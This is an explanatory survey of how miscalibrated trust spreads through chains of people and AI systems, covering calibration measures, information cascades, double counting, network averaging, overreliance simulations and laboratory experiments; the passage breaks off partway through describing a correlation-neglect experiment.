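# How Miscalibrated Trust Spreads Through Chains of People and AI Systems

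## What miscalibrated trust is and how it passes along a chain

Miscalibrated trust is trust in a source that is higher or lower than the source's reliability warrants. A nurse who accepts every reading from a faulty monitor trusts it too much, and a nurse who ignores a good monitor because it once gave a false alarm trusts it too little. Researchers have studied the problem for decades in cockpits, on ships and in factories, usually where one person relies on one machine. Many decisions now depend on a chain of people and programs. A clerk enters a figure, a program summarises the file, an official reads the summary, and a minister acts on the official's report, with none of them repeating the earlier work.

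A chain of reliance is a series or network of decision-makers, human or machine, in which each uses the output of earlier ones. Upstream means earlier in the chain, and downstream means later. People downstream usually see a conclusion without learning how it was checked, or whether it was checked at all. They judge it by how sure it sounds and who passed it on, both of which can mislead.

### The machines in the chain

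A language model is a program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece from the text so far and then picking one. Developers set these probabilities by training the program on very large collections of writing. This process produces fluent sentences whether or not they are true. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) describes the large models as having hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers or more, and lists summaries, translation and question answering among their uses.

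An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task over several steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Each step uses text from the one before, so even a single agent contains a small chain of reliance. A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages or build on one another's work. For example, one agent might draft a plan, another retrieve documents, and another carry out the plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025, and lists multi-agent systems among the areas where the principles for managing risk are still being researched.

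### Confidence, calibration and expressed certainty

Confidence is the probability that a person or system assigns, explicitly or implicitly, to a claim being correct. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a system perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level *p*, a fraction *p* of its answers are correct. Of a hundred answers given at 80% confidence, eighty should be correct. Because calibration is a property of a set of answers, someone who is 80% sure of one answer and turns out to be wrong may still be well calibrated.

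The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by their confidence, compares the accuracy of each bin with its average confidence, and averages the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin *m*. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, states 90% confidence for each, and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. The system is overconfident because its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy.

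The formula drops the sign of each difference, so it cannot show whether confidence is too high or too low. If 50 answers have 90% confidence and another 50 have 50%, and 70% of each group are right, the ECE is again 20 points, although average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%. Subtracting average accuracy from average confidence does show direction, giving +20 points in the earlier case and zero in this one.

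A worse flaw of ECE is that it doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system that attaches 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, yet, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, its right and wrong answers carry the same number. A downstream reader with time to check thirty answers out of a hundred can't use that number to choose which thirty. The Brier score does reflect this separation. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. At 70% accuracy, a system that always states 90% scores 0.25, one that always states 70% scores 0.21, and one that puts 100% on its right answers and 0% on its wrong ones scores zero.

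Current language models can be overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. Five models had worse Brier scores than a guesser who picks among four options at random and always states 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. The study's main finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, has little support because both models' scores round to 0.103 and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The spread across all 15 models, from 0.103 to 0.367, is stronger evidence that a buyer cannot take calibration for granted. Calibration also varies with difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated an average confidence of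 80.5% when 92.0% of their answers were right, on a task that allowed a margin of 20 years, but overconfidence rose as the margin narrowed. A measure of a model's overconfidence therefore applies only to the kind of question tested, and a chain may well use the model on another kind.

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds, regardless of how confident its author is or whether it is true. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks doubt, such as "may" or "suggests". With language models, the gap between confidence and expressed certainty can be wide. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probabilities a model computes internally from the confidence it states in words, and both from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model may be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on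 another. Most people and programs downstream see only the text, so they can't detect doubt in the internal probabilities unless the wording expresses it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also checked the public reports on nine recent model releases and found results from dozens of capability and safety tests but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. If the pattern holds, anyone building a chain out of these models has to either measure their calibration first or guess at it.

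### Trust and reliance

People often use "trust" to mean both what someone feels about a source and what they do with its output. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, distinguishes the two. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the source's output. The review connects them through a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand, or distrust it but use it anyway because they are short of time.

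Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us* reconciles the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. The older distinction between attitude and behavior is more practical for chains because it can describe people who lower their opinion of a source but keep using it as before. It also helps describe AI agents accurately, since it is doubtful that they have attitudes, but an observer can see whether they act on a claim from upstream.

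Both too much trust and too little can do damage. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. To measure them, experimenters usually ask for a person's own answer, show the machine's advice, then ask again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance when a person starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches. A person who starts out wrong, receives right advice and keeps their answer has under-relied. Measuring only how often people agree with the machine would not reveal either error. Someone who accepts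 everything from a system that is right 95% of the time agrees with it perfectly and does well overall, but over-relies in the other 5% of cases. Trust questionnaires are not enough either, according to Raees and Papangelis's *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), because stated trust does not show whether people tell good advice from bad.

The laboratory definition fits chains imperfectly because the official who reads a summary has no first answer of her own to abandon. Eigner and Händler's description of over-reliance as a failure to correct a wrong recommendation fits her case better. How much she over-relies depends on what a check would have caught.

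The two errors may not be equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that a community health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and supervisors, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This is persuasive as long as the fallback exists, but where an organisation has replaced its older procedure with the chain, unwarranted distrust becomes harmful too.

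### Three things that travel

A chain can pass on a wrong claim, inflated certainty about a claim, or a source's undeserved reputation. These often occur together, but any of them can occur alone.

A false claim can pass along a whole chain without anyone's trust being miscalibrated. For example, a laboratory reports with 95% confidence that a water sample is clean. That confidence is accurate, because about five in a hundred such reports turn out false, but this report is one of the false ones. The town council repeats the result with the 95% attached, and it trusts the laboratory as much as it should.

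Suppose an engineer writes that a pump "may have" a cracked seal, which she thinks is 60% likely. Her manager writes in a summary that the seal is cracked, and the repair team treats this as settled. The seal does turn out to be cracked, so nobody passed on a false claim, and nobody trusted the engineer more than her record warrants. But this is still certainty inflation, because the manager stated the claim with more certainty than the engineer had, without any new evidence. If the office treats a hundred such notes the same way, it will feel sure of all of them and be wrong in roughly forty cases.

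A source's reputation can reach people before any of its claims do. Suppose one hospital tells another that a transcription service is excellent, though nobody has measured its work, which is mediocre. The second hospital signs a contract before receiving a single transcript. Its belief that the service is excellent is itself a wrong claim held too firmly, but unlike a belief about a pump, it raises in advance the credibility of everything the service later sends, good or bad.

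People often trust sources they have never dealt with. Lee and See discuss how reputation and gossip shape this trust, and give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role. Trust is calibrated when it matches the source's actual reliability, so it can be calibrated even if its basis is thin. In their review of 65 papers, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) allow that a shopper who trusts an online shop for its polished design may happen to trust it to the right degree. But when trust has a thin basis, nothing keeps it matched to reliability if the source gets worse.

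### Two reviewers who trust each other

Miscalibrated trust can also disable a safeguard that looks sound on paper. Suppose, with invented figures, that a screening system errs in 10% of cases and that two reviewers look at its output in turn. Each would catch 80% of the errors if she checked every case, and so would miss 20%. If both do check everything, and their misses are independent, the final error rate is

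0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

But each reviewer trusts the system and her colleague, and checks only 30% of cases. She then catches 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the errors and lets 76% through. With independent checks the final rate is

0.1 × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%.

In 10,000 cases the system makes 1,000 errors. The manager who trusts the double review expects 40 to get through, but about 578 do. One reviewer who checked every case would miss 200. It would take six reviewers who each check 30% of the cases to match her.

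Skipping a case seems sensible to each reviewer because she expects her colleague's check to bring the error rate down to 2% anyway. The actual rate without her check is 7.6%, because her colleague reasons the same way and skips cases too. Each reviewer is right about the other's skill but overestimates how often the other uses it.

The result depends on which cases the reviewers pick. If both happen to check the same 30%, and errors are no more common there than elsewhere, nobody checks the other 70% and the final error rate rises to 7.1%. If the 30% of cases with the system's lowest confidence scores contain 90% of the errors, and both reviewers check those cases, the rate falls to about 1.4%. Checking few cases becomes a problem when the choice of cases has nothing to do with where the errors are.

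Such exact numbers are seldom available for real chains. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) synthesises earlier studies from health care, journalism, defence and other fields, and describes the same tendency to rubber-stamp AI recommendations, often because they are fluent and seem objective. It also describes the multi-agent version, in which one agent's output is another's input and errors become hard to trace. It does not report how often reviewers skip their checks.

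### The kinds of evidence

Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions. For instance, mathematical models explain how sensible people end up in an information cascade, where they follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, and why double counting (treating reports that share a source as if they were independent) makes a group too sure. Experiments are needed to test whether real people and machines meet those assumptions. In an experiment, the researcher knows the truth and controls what each participant sees, so cause and effect are fairly clear, but the tasks are artificial and the stakes are low.

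Experiments on people who take advice from machines come closest to the everyday case, but they cover a narrow range of people and systems. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI, which leaves open how trained professionals behave with the systems they use at work. The standard design also pairs one judge with one adviser, so it tests only a single link, and researchers have to infer what happens along the rest of the chain.

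Researchers can study a whole chain in experiments with AI agents, since they can repeat a run many times and keep every message. But the results may hold only for the models and instructions tested, and models change within months. Attack studies, in which researchers deliberately try to create false confidence, show that a weakness exists but don't measure how often anyone exploits it.

Documented failures in courts, science and government involve real stakes, which laboratory studies lack. But they are a skewed sample, because investigators write up the chains that failed, while chains in which someone caught the error in time leave little record. Trials of remedies compare a chain with and without some change, such as a required second check or a record of where each claim came from. A good trial shows whether the change reduced errors under the test conditions, provided it also counts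 the correct claims that people downstream now reject.

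## What theory says about confidence passed from one decision-maker to the next

To judge whether a chain has inflated anyone's confidence, one needs to know how confident its last member ought to be. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, sets an upper limit. Let $X$ be the truth, $Y$ a source's report about it, and $Z$ the version that a relay passes on after seeing only $Y$. The data-processing inequality is

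$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A relay with no evidence of its own can shorten a report, translate it or put it more forcefully, but it cannot add information about the truth.

Take a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 80% of the time. A relay passes the report on but flips it 10% of the time, for instance by dropping a "not". The relayed report is right if the source was right and the relay copied faithfully, or if the source was wrong and the slip happened to correct the mistake:

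0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

After another relay of the same kind, the warranted confidence falls to 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 ≈ 0.69. Each relay removes a fifth of whatever confidence remains above 50%, so ten relays leave about 53%. If every relay copies perfectly, the warranted confidence stays at 80% however long the chain is. It never rises above 80%, however many people repeat the claim.

The confidence that a relayed message warrants is a weighted average of the confidence warranted by each possible original. Suppose the manager who wrote up the pump writes "the seal is cracked" both when his engineer is 60% sure and when she is 90% sure, and the two cases are equally common. A reader who knows this should be 75% sure every time. Over many notes the reader will be well calibrated, but won't be able to tell which pumps the engineer was less sure about.

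All this holds only if the relay has no evidence of its own. An editor who knows the field may be right to raise or lower the confidence of a claim she passes on, and so may a language model trained on relevant data.

### Discounting a source, and whether trust is transitive

In the example, the reader knows how often the relay errs. Usually a reader has only an opinion of the relay's reliability, and may be unsure of that opinion. Subjective logic, a calculus developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, splits an opinion about a claim into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. The probability of the claim is then $b + au$, where the base rate $a$ is the probability one would give the claim with no evidence.

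Suppose Ana hears a claim from Boris. Write $b_x, d_x, u_x$ for Boris's opinion of the claim and $b_T, d_T, u_T$ for Ana's opinion of Boris as an informant. Jøsang's original discounting rule gives Ana the opinion

$$b = b_T b_x, \qquad d = b_T d_x, \qquad u = d_T + u_T + b_T u_x$$

Ana takes over Boris's belief and disbelief in proportion to her belief in him, and the rest becomes uncertainty. If Boris's opinion is (0.7 belief, 0.1 disbelief, 0.2 uncertainty) with a base rate of 0.5, his probability is 0.8. If Ana's opinion of him is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), she ends up with (0.56, 0.08, 0.36), a probability of 0.74. Someone who trusts Ana to the same degree gets 0.69. These probabilities match those for the relay that flips one report in ten, because both procedures multiply the part above 50% by 0.8. Subjective logic also records how much of the final opinion is uncertainty, which rises from Boris's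 0.2 to 0.49 after two links. The 69% figure alone doesn't show this.

The rule turns Ana's distrust of Boris into uncertainty about the claim, a choice that isn't mathematically necessary. If she thought he was a habitual liar, she might reasonably conclude the opposite of what he told her, and other versions of the rule allow for that.

Computer scientists have also disagreed about whether trust can pass along a chain. Unlike "taller than", trust is not transitive. If Ana is taller than Boris and Boris is taller than Carla, then Ana is taller than Carla. But if Ana trusts Boris's judgement of bridges and Boris trusts Carla with his children, it doesn't follow that Ana should trust Carla with either. Keeping to one subject isn't enough, since a good engineer may be a poor judge of other engineers. Jøsang's answer is to separate trust in someone's own work from trust in their recommendations.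 Ana may then rely on Carla's opinion of a bridge if she trusts Boris to recommend engineers and he trusts Carla as an engineer.

This answer seems right, but it requires someone to estimate how well Boris recommends, which is harder than estimating how well he builds. The discounting rule also covers only one path. Ana may hear the claim from Dina as well, and if Boris and Dina both got it from Carla, Ana can't count their reports as separate evidence.

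### Information cascades

People often pass on a decision without saying how confident they are in it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models what happens when people decide in turn and each sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

In a simple model, doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new drug, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each doctor has private evidence from her own patients that points the right way 70% of the time, independently of the other doctors' evidence. A doctor who finds the two options equally good tosses a fair coin.

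Lena decides first and follows her evidence. If she adopts, Marc, who comes next, can infer that her evidence favoured the drug. He adopts if his does too. If his points the other way, the two pieces cancel and he tosses the coin. Nadia then sees two adoptions. If the drug really is better, the probability of that sequence is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595,

and if the drug is worse it is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195.

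So the two adoptions give odds of 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3 to 1, that the drug is better. If Nadia's own patients provide evidence against the drug, the odds are multiplied by 3/7 and are still about 1.3 to 1 in its favour. She therefore adopts the drug whatever her patients have shown her. The next doctor learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did, so every later doctor adopts the drug too.

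Lena and Marc make opposite choices 21% of the time. Their decisions then cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. After ten doctors, the chance that no cascade has begun is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. About 25% of cascades settle on the wrong option (0.195/(0.595 + 0.195)). A doctor late in the queue is therefore right 75% of the time, slightly better than the 70% she would manage alone. If twenty doctors had published their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 97% of the time.

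In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) independently reached a similar result and gave a more drastic example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, initially believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Ninety-nine then get private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The next person's signal cancels hers, so he relies on the initial belief and goes to A too. Everyone ends up there, although the signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better. Each follower chooses sensibly for himself, but his choice doesn't reveal his own signal to those behind him. In Banerjee's more general model, people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

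The order in which people decide also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that if the best-informed person decides first, everyone after her copies her and their own evidence goes unused. Later people would be better off if she were slightly less well informed than they are, because the second person would then use his own evidence. An organisation that wants to draw on several reviewers' knowledge might do better to have the most expert reviewer decide last.

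The cascade in the example depends on two conditions. The doctors see only a yes or a no, not how close each decision was, and none of them has evidence strong enough to overrule the crowd. Eyster and Rabin (2010) review results in which relaxing either condition is enough for rational people to reach the truth in the long run. If choices reveal fine differences in confidence, later people can infer the evidence behind them. If very strong private evidence turns up now and then, somebody eventually breaks a wrong cascade, and the others understand why. The share of wrong cascades also depends on details such as how doctors break ties. It falls from 25% to about 16% if doctors who are torn follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin.

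Rational members of a cascade know how little evidence supports it. Suppose the first twenty doctors have all adopted the drug. The eighteen who came after Lena and Marc added no information, so twenty adoptions still warrant odds of only about 3 to 1 in the drug's favor. Now a health agency publishes a study against the drug. Studies of this kind are right 65% of the time, so this one is weaker than one doctor's private evidence, but it lowers the odds to about 1.6 to 1. The next doctor will now adopt or reject the drug depending on how their own patients did on it, so choices carry information again.

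Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much releasing public information helps when private signals are right 75% of the time. With no public information, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. New public evidence helps everybody once a cascade is under way, but a weak public report before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it makes the early choices less informative.

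### Counting the same evidence many times

Someone who sees the twenty adoptions and doesn't think about cascades may treat each one as separate evidence. One signal that is right 70% of the time gives odds of 7 to 3, so twenty independent signals would give (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million to 1. The twenty adoptions warrant odds of only 3 to 1, and the entire difference comes from counting the same evidence more than once.

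Eyster and Rabin built a theory of herding on this mistake. Their naive decision-makers assume that everyone ahead of them acted on private information alone, when those people were also watching others. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) give an everyday example, in which a shopper assumes that each buyer of a popular new product has independent good news about it. Naive people make this mistake because they don't think it through, not because they believe others are too foolish to learn from one another.

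To show how strong the effect is, Eyster and Rabin chose conditions in which rational people always reach the truth. Private signals come in every strength, and each person announces exactly how confident she is. Arguments about evidence are easiest to follow in log odds, the logarithm of the odds, because there independent pieces of evidence simply add up. If $\ell_k$ is the log odds that person $k$'s private signal supports, a rational person $t$ announces the plain sum $\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_t$. A naive one announces

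$$\ell_t + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} 2^{\,t-1-k}\,\ell_k$$

The doubling starts with the third person, who adds up the first two announcements. The second announcement already included the first signal, so she counts that signal twice. The fourth person counts it four times, once from the first announcement, once from the second and twice from the third. By the tenth person, the first signal has a weight of 256, as much as all the other signals combined.

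Suppose each of the ten signals is 70% reliable, and the first two are wrong while the other eight are right. A rational tenth person subtracts the two wrong signals from the eight right ones, and the remaining six give odds of about 161 to 1 for the truth. A naive tenth person gives the two wrong signals a combined weight of 384 and the eight right ones a combined weight of 128, which leaves her with the equivalent of 256 signals for the falsehood.

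Rational people cannot often be both very confident and wrong. Suppose a claim starts out as likely to be true as false. If it is false, a rational person can become 99% confident of it at most one time in 99, because otherwise fewer than 99% of such beliefs would be right. A rational herd can still be wrong fairly often, like the 25% above, but then it cannot be very confident. In Eyster and Rabin's main simulation, naive herds ended up fully confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time. When a confident mistake does enough harm, naive people would do better to ignore all evidence and always answer "fifty-fifty".

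Naive certainty is also much harder to shift. Two public findings against the drug, each right 70% of the time, are enough to turn a rational reader of the twenty adoptions against it. A naive reader needs twenty such findings just to return to even odds. With forty adoptions she would need forty, while the rational reader would still need two. Each new follower therefore makes a false belief harder to correct among naive readers, but not among rational ones. Conclusive proof would still overturn the naive reader's certainty, but the result assumes that nobody ever receives it.

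Eyster and Rabin concede that complete naivety is an unrealistic simplification. Most people are probably only partly naive, and it takes laboratory tests of cascades to find out how much. There is no reason to expect AI agents to be naive to the same degree. The theory does establish that naivety has little to do with stupidity, since the naive person reads every signal correctly, calculates without error, and is mistaken only about where other people's confidence came from.

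### Averaging opinions in a network

Evidence moves in one direction through a queue, but people in an office or an online community hear from one another repeatedly, so a claim can return to someone who helped to start it. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the failure to allow for this repetition persuasion bias. They show that a person's influence on the group's opinion then depends on how well connected she is as well as how accurate she is, so a mediocre source with many listeners can have more influence than a good one with few.

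How much damage this does depends on the shape of the network. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied people who start with independent, unbiased but noisy estimates of some quantity and then repeatedly replace their estimate with a weighted average of their neighbours' estimates. This rule goes back largely to Morris DeGroot's work of 1974. If $T_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$, and $p^{(t)}$ lists everybody's estimates in round $t$, then

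$$p^{(t)} = T\,p^{(t-1)}$$

The estimates converge to a consensus if everyone can reach everyone else through the network, except in networks where opinions oscillate forever. The consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and each person's weight is her influence. A person has a lot of influence if influential people listen to her.

Golub and Jackson's main result is that, as the group grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. Otherwise, one person's initial error continues to distort the consensus however large the group becomes. If all ties are mutual and people weight their neighbours equally, influence is proportional to the number of neighbours, so the consensus fails to approach the truth only if someone keeps a fixed share of all the links as the group grows.

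Suppose each employee repeatedly gives equal weight to their own view and the manager's, while the manager averages everyone's views equally, including her own. In an office of 100, the manager's influence on the consensus is 100/298, about a third, and it stays near a third in an office of a million. If her first estimate is 30 points too high, the consensus will be about 10 points too high, no matter how many well-informed people work there.

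A source does more harm when everyone consults it and it never changes its answer. Suppose each person gives 10% of the weight to a fixed answer from a shared language model and 90% to colleagues' views. The largest disagreement with the model then shrinks by at least 10% each round. After twenty rounds, no more than about 12% of it is left, and eventually everyone holds the model's view. This example applies Golub and Jackson's rule, in which the weights never change, even if a source turns out to be wrong. It is not a finding about real offices, where people get fresh evidence and can stop listening to a source.

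Golub and Jackson's result is more hopeful than earlier work. DeMarzo and colleagues had found that naive averaging makes the best use of a fixed group's information only if the weights satisfy a very strict condition. Golub and Jackson require only that errors become negligible in a large group, and many networks meet that standard. Roughly, no small group may receive far more attention than it gives, and small groups must listen to the rest. But the result also requires independent starting estimates. If everyone formed a first opinion from the same faulty document, averaging would preserve the error even if everyone had equal influence.

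Averaging cannot move anyone beyond the most extreme opinion the group started with, so this model describes a wrong consensus but not the runaway certainty of Eyster and Rabin's herds. Members can still become that certain if they also mistake their agreement for confirmation. The speed of their agreement is not evidence that they are right either, since Golub and Jackson found that the speed of consensus is unrelated to its accuracy.

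### Feedback over time

None of these models lets people decide whether to check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) focuses on that decision. For each task in a long series, simulated users work alone, accept an AI system's answer unchecked, or spend time and effort checking it. They usually choose whichever option seems best given their current trust in the system.

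Two feedback loops drive the simulation. In the first, what a user observes changes her trust, and her trust changes what she does next. If she checks an answer, she learns how good it was, but if she accepts it unchecked, she gets a weaker and more favorable impression of it. In the second, seeing colleagues accept answers unchecked makes doing the same more attractive, so she checks less, and others see that in turn.

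A simplified version shows when the loop through colleagues can tip a whole group. Let $u$ be the share of people who accept answers unchecked, $s$ the strength of the social pull, $c$ the advantage of being careful, and $\theta$ how reliably people choose the option that seems better. The group is in equilibrium when

$$u = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta (su - c)}}$$

The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve in $u$ with a maximum slope of $\theta s/4$. Two stable equilibria can exist only if the slope exceeds 1 somewhere, so $\theta s$ must exceed 4. The advantage of care, $c$, must also lie in a middle range. With $\theta = 10$ and $s = 0.6$, that range is about 0.26 to 0.34. At $c = 0.3$, the same group can settle with either 7% or 93% of its members accepting answers unchecked, depending on the share who did so at the start.

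Biswas ran the full simulation with 400 users who differed in ability and in skill at checking. With a poor AI system and hard tasks, raising the social pull from 0 to 0.6 cut checking from 29% of choices to 0.2%. But the decline was smooth, and groups that began with high trust ended in the same state as groups that began with low trust, because chance and differences between users blurred the tipping point. In a real organisation, checking would decline slowly, which is easier to miss than a sudden collapse.

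Without the social pull, learning from colleagues did little harm. When users shared their experiences of the system, their trust became more alike but the average hardly moved, because everyone was using the same system on the same kinds of tasks. Well-connected users shifted the average only when they passed on opinions instead of experiences. This fits Golub and Jackson's concern about influential members, but only for groups where people share opinions.

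Biswas doesn't fit the model to data, whereas researchers have fitted the contagion model to AI agents. The collapse of checking also follows fairly directly from the assumption that people are drawn to copy others' carelessness. The comparison of remedies needs even more caution. Making colleagues' checking visible restored checking completely, whereas making checks easier raised it only from 4% to 12%. But Biswas set the pull of visible checking at 1.0 and that of visible carelessness at 0.3. When visible checking had a weaker pull, checking recovered only partly, so the simulation isn't a sufficient basis for an organisation to choose between the remedies.

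In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) considers tasks where checking is barely possible. The example is a government body that uses language models to forecast geopolitics. Such forecasts are hard to score because the outcomes come late and have many causes. Errors therefore go uncorrected, and analysts take the lack of correction as a sign that the tool works, so they trust it and use it more. Oversight then begins to look like a waste of money, and other departments adopt the tool because this one seems satisfied with it.

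An example with invented figures shows the weak step in the analysts' reasoning. Suppose a tool is initially equally likely to be 95% or 70% accurate, and twenty uses have passed without a complaint. If every error comes to light, the odds are now about 450 to 1 that the tool is the more accurate one. If only one error in twenty comes to light, the odds are about 1.3 to 1. An analyst who assumes she would have heard about mistakes is making an error much like the naive herder's, because she treats the lack of complaints as evidence without asking how likely a mistake was to be noticed and reported.

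Pilditch offers an argument without measurements, and considers the objection that trust might never build up without proof that a tool works. Pilditch replies that a tool can still spread because it saves money and time and because people fear falling behind. That is plausible, but it changes the claim, since people may then rely on a tool they don't particularly trust. Human forecasters also work without clear feedback, so poor feedback alone doesn't show that the AI tool is the worse choice.

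Biswas's simulation includes a version of the same mechanism, because users who don't check receive a signal that makes the system look better than it is. The effect was small: average trust in a poor system ended at 0.53 if users didn't observe its errors and at 0.50 if they did. Imitation, by contrast, almost eliminated checking. Pilditch's mechanism may still be harder to correct than imitation, because a manager can make colleagues' checking visible but can't check a ten-year forecast soon after it is made. Pilditch also expects analysts' forecasting skill to decline as they stop using it, which would leave fewer people able to recognise a bad forecast even after the evidence arrives.

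## Experiments on people who learn from one another

Laboratory experiments can test whether people weigh earlier choices correctly, as the cascade model assumes, or mistake them for independent evidence, as the theory of double counting assumes.

### Cascades with urns and balls

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the cascade model into a game for six players. One urn contained two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and another contained two marked "b" and one marked "a". The experimenters chose an urn by rolling a die and kept the choice secret. Each player in turn privately saw one ball from the chosen urn and guessed aloud which urn it was. The ball went back into the urn before the next player's turn. A correct guess earned two dollars.

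A single ball points to the right urn two times out of three. If the first two players follow their own balls and both guess urn A, a third player who sees a "b" should still guess A, because the odds favor A by 2 to 1. In 56 rounds with these urns, enough early guesses agreed to make a cascade possible, and cascades formed in 41 of them (73%). Some cascades settled on the wrong urn. The first two guesses are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so about one cascade in five should be wrong even if every player reasons correctly.

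The guesses don't show whether the players reasoned carefully, since someone who double-counts would follow the crowd too.

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled the data from 13 such experiments to find out whether people follow others too much or too little. For each situation that players had faced, he estimated how often contradicting their own signal would have been the better choice. Players should have contradicted their signal once it was more likely to be wrong than right, but on average they did so only when the odds that it was wrong passed 2 to 1. In an earlier version of the paper, he calculated that where following others was the better choice, players earned 53% of what they could have earned, hardly more than by guessing at random.

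On these figures, people follow others far too little, but Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on the paper, found a flaw in the method. Weizsäcker had estimated how reliable the signals were from the signals that happened to be drawn, although the players knew the true proportions. If the balls in one experiment happened to mislead people unusually often, a player who sensibly trusted her ball would look stubborn. When Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues applied the same method to simulated players who judged the odds correctly and made only random slips, those players also appeared to rely too much on their own signals.

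Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true proportions, on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. The bias shrank but didn't disappear, and players now switched at odds of about 1.6 to 1. When following others was the better choice, players did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87% of what was possible. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time and earned 93% of what was possible. In a single experiment with nearly 20,000 decisions, the same three economists found almost no bias, so the size of the effect may depend on how much practice players get.

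A player who relies on her own ball for too long loses money, but she helps the people after her, because her guess still tells them what she saw. The results also don't support the idea that people copy too readily. They don't rule out double counting, because a person can put too much weight on her own evidence and still treat other people's guesses as independent of one another. This second mistake is hard to detect when players see at most a handful of earlier guesses, all of them yes or no.

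### A direct test of double counting

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, used computers in place of other people and told participants exactly how the computers worked. The participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held and earned more for closer estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was noisy but right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: of A and B, of A and C, and of A and D.

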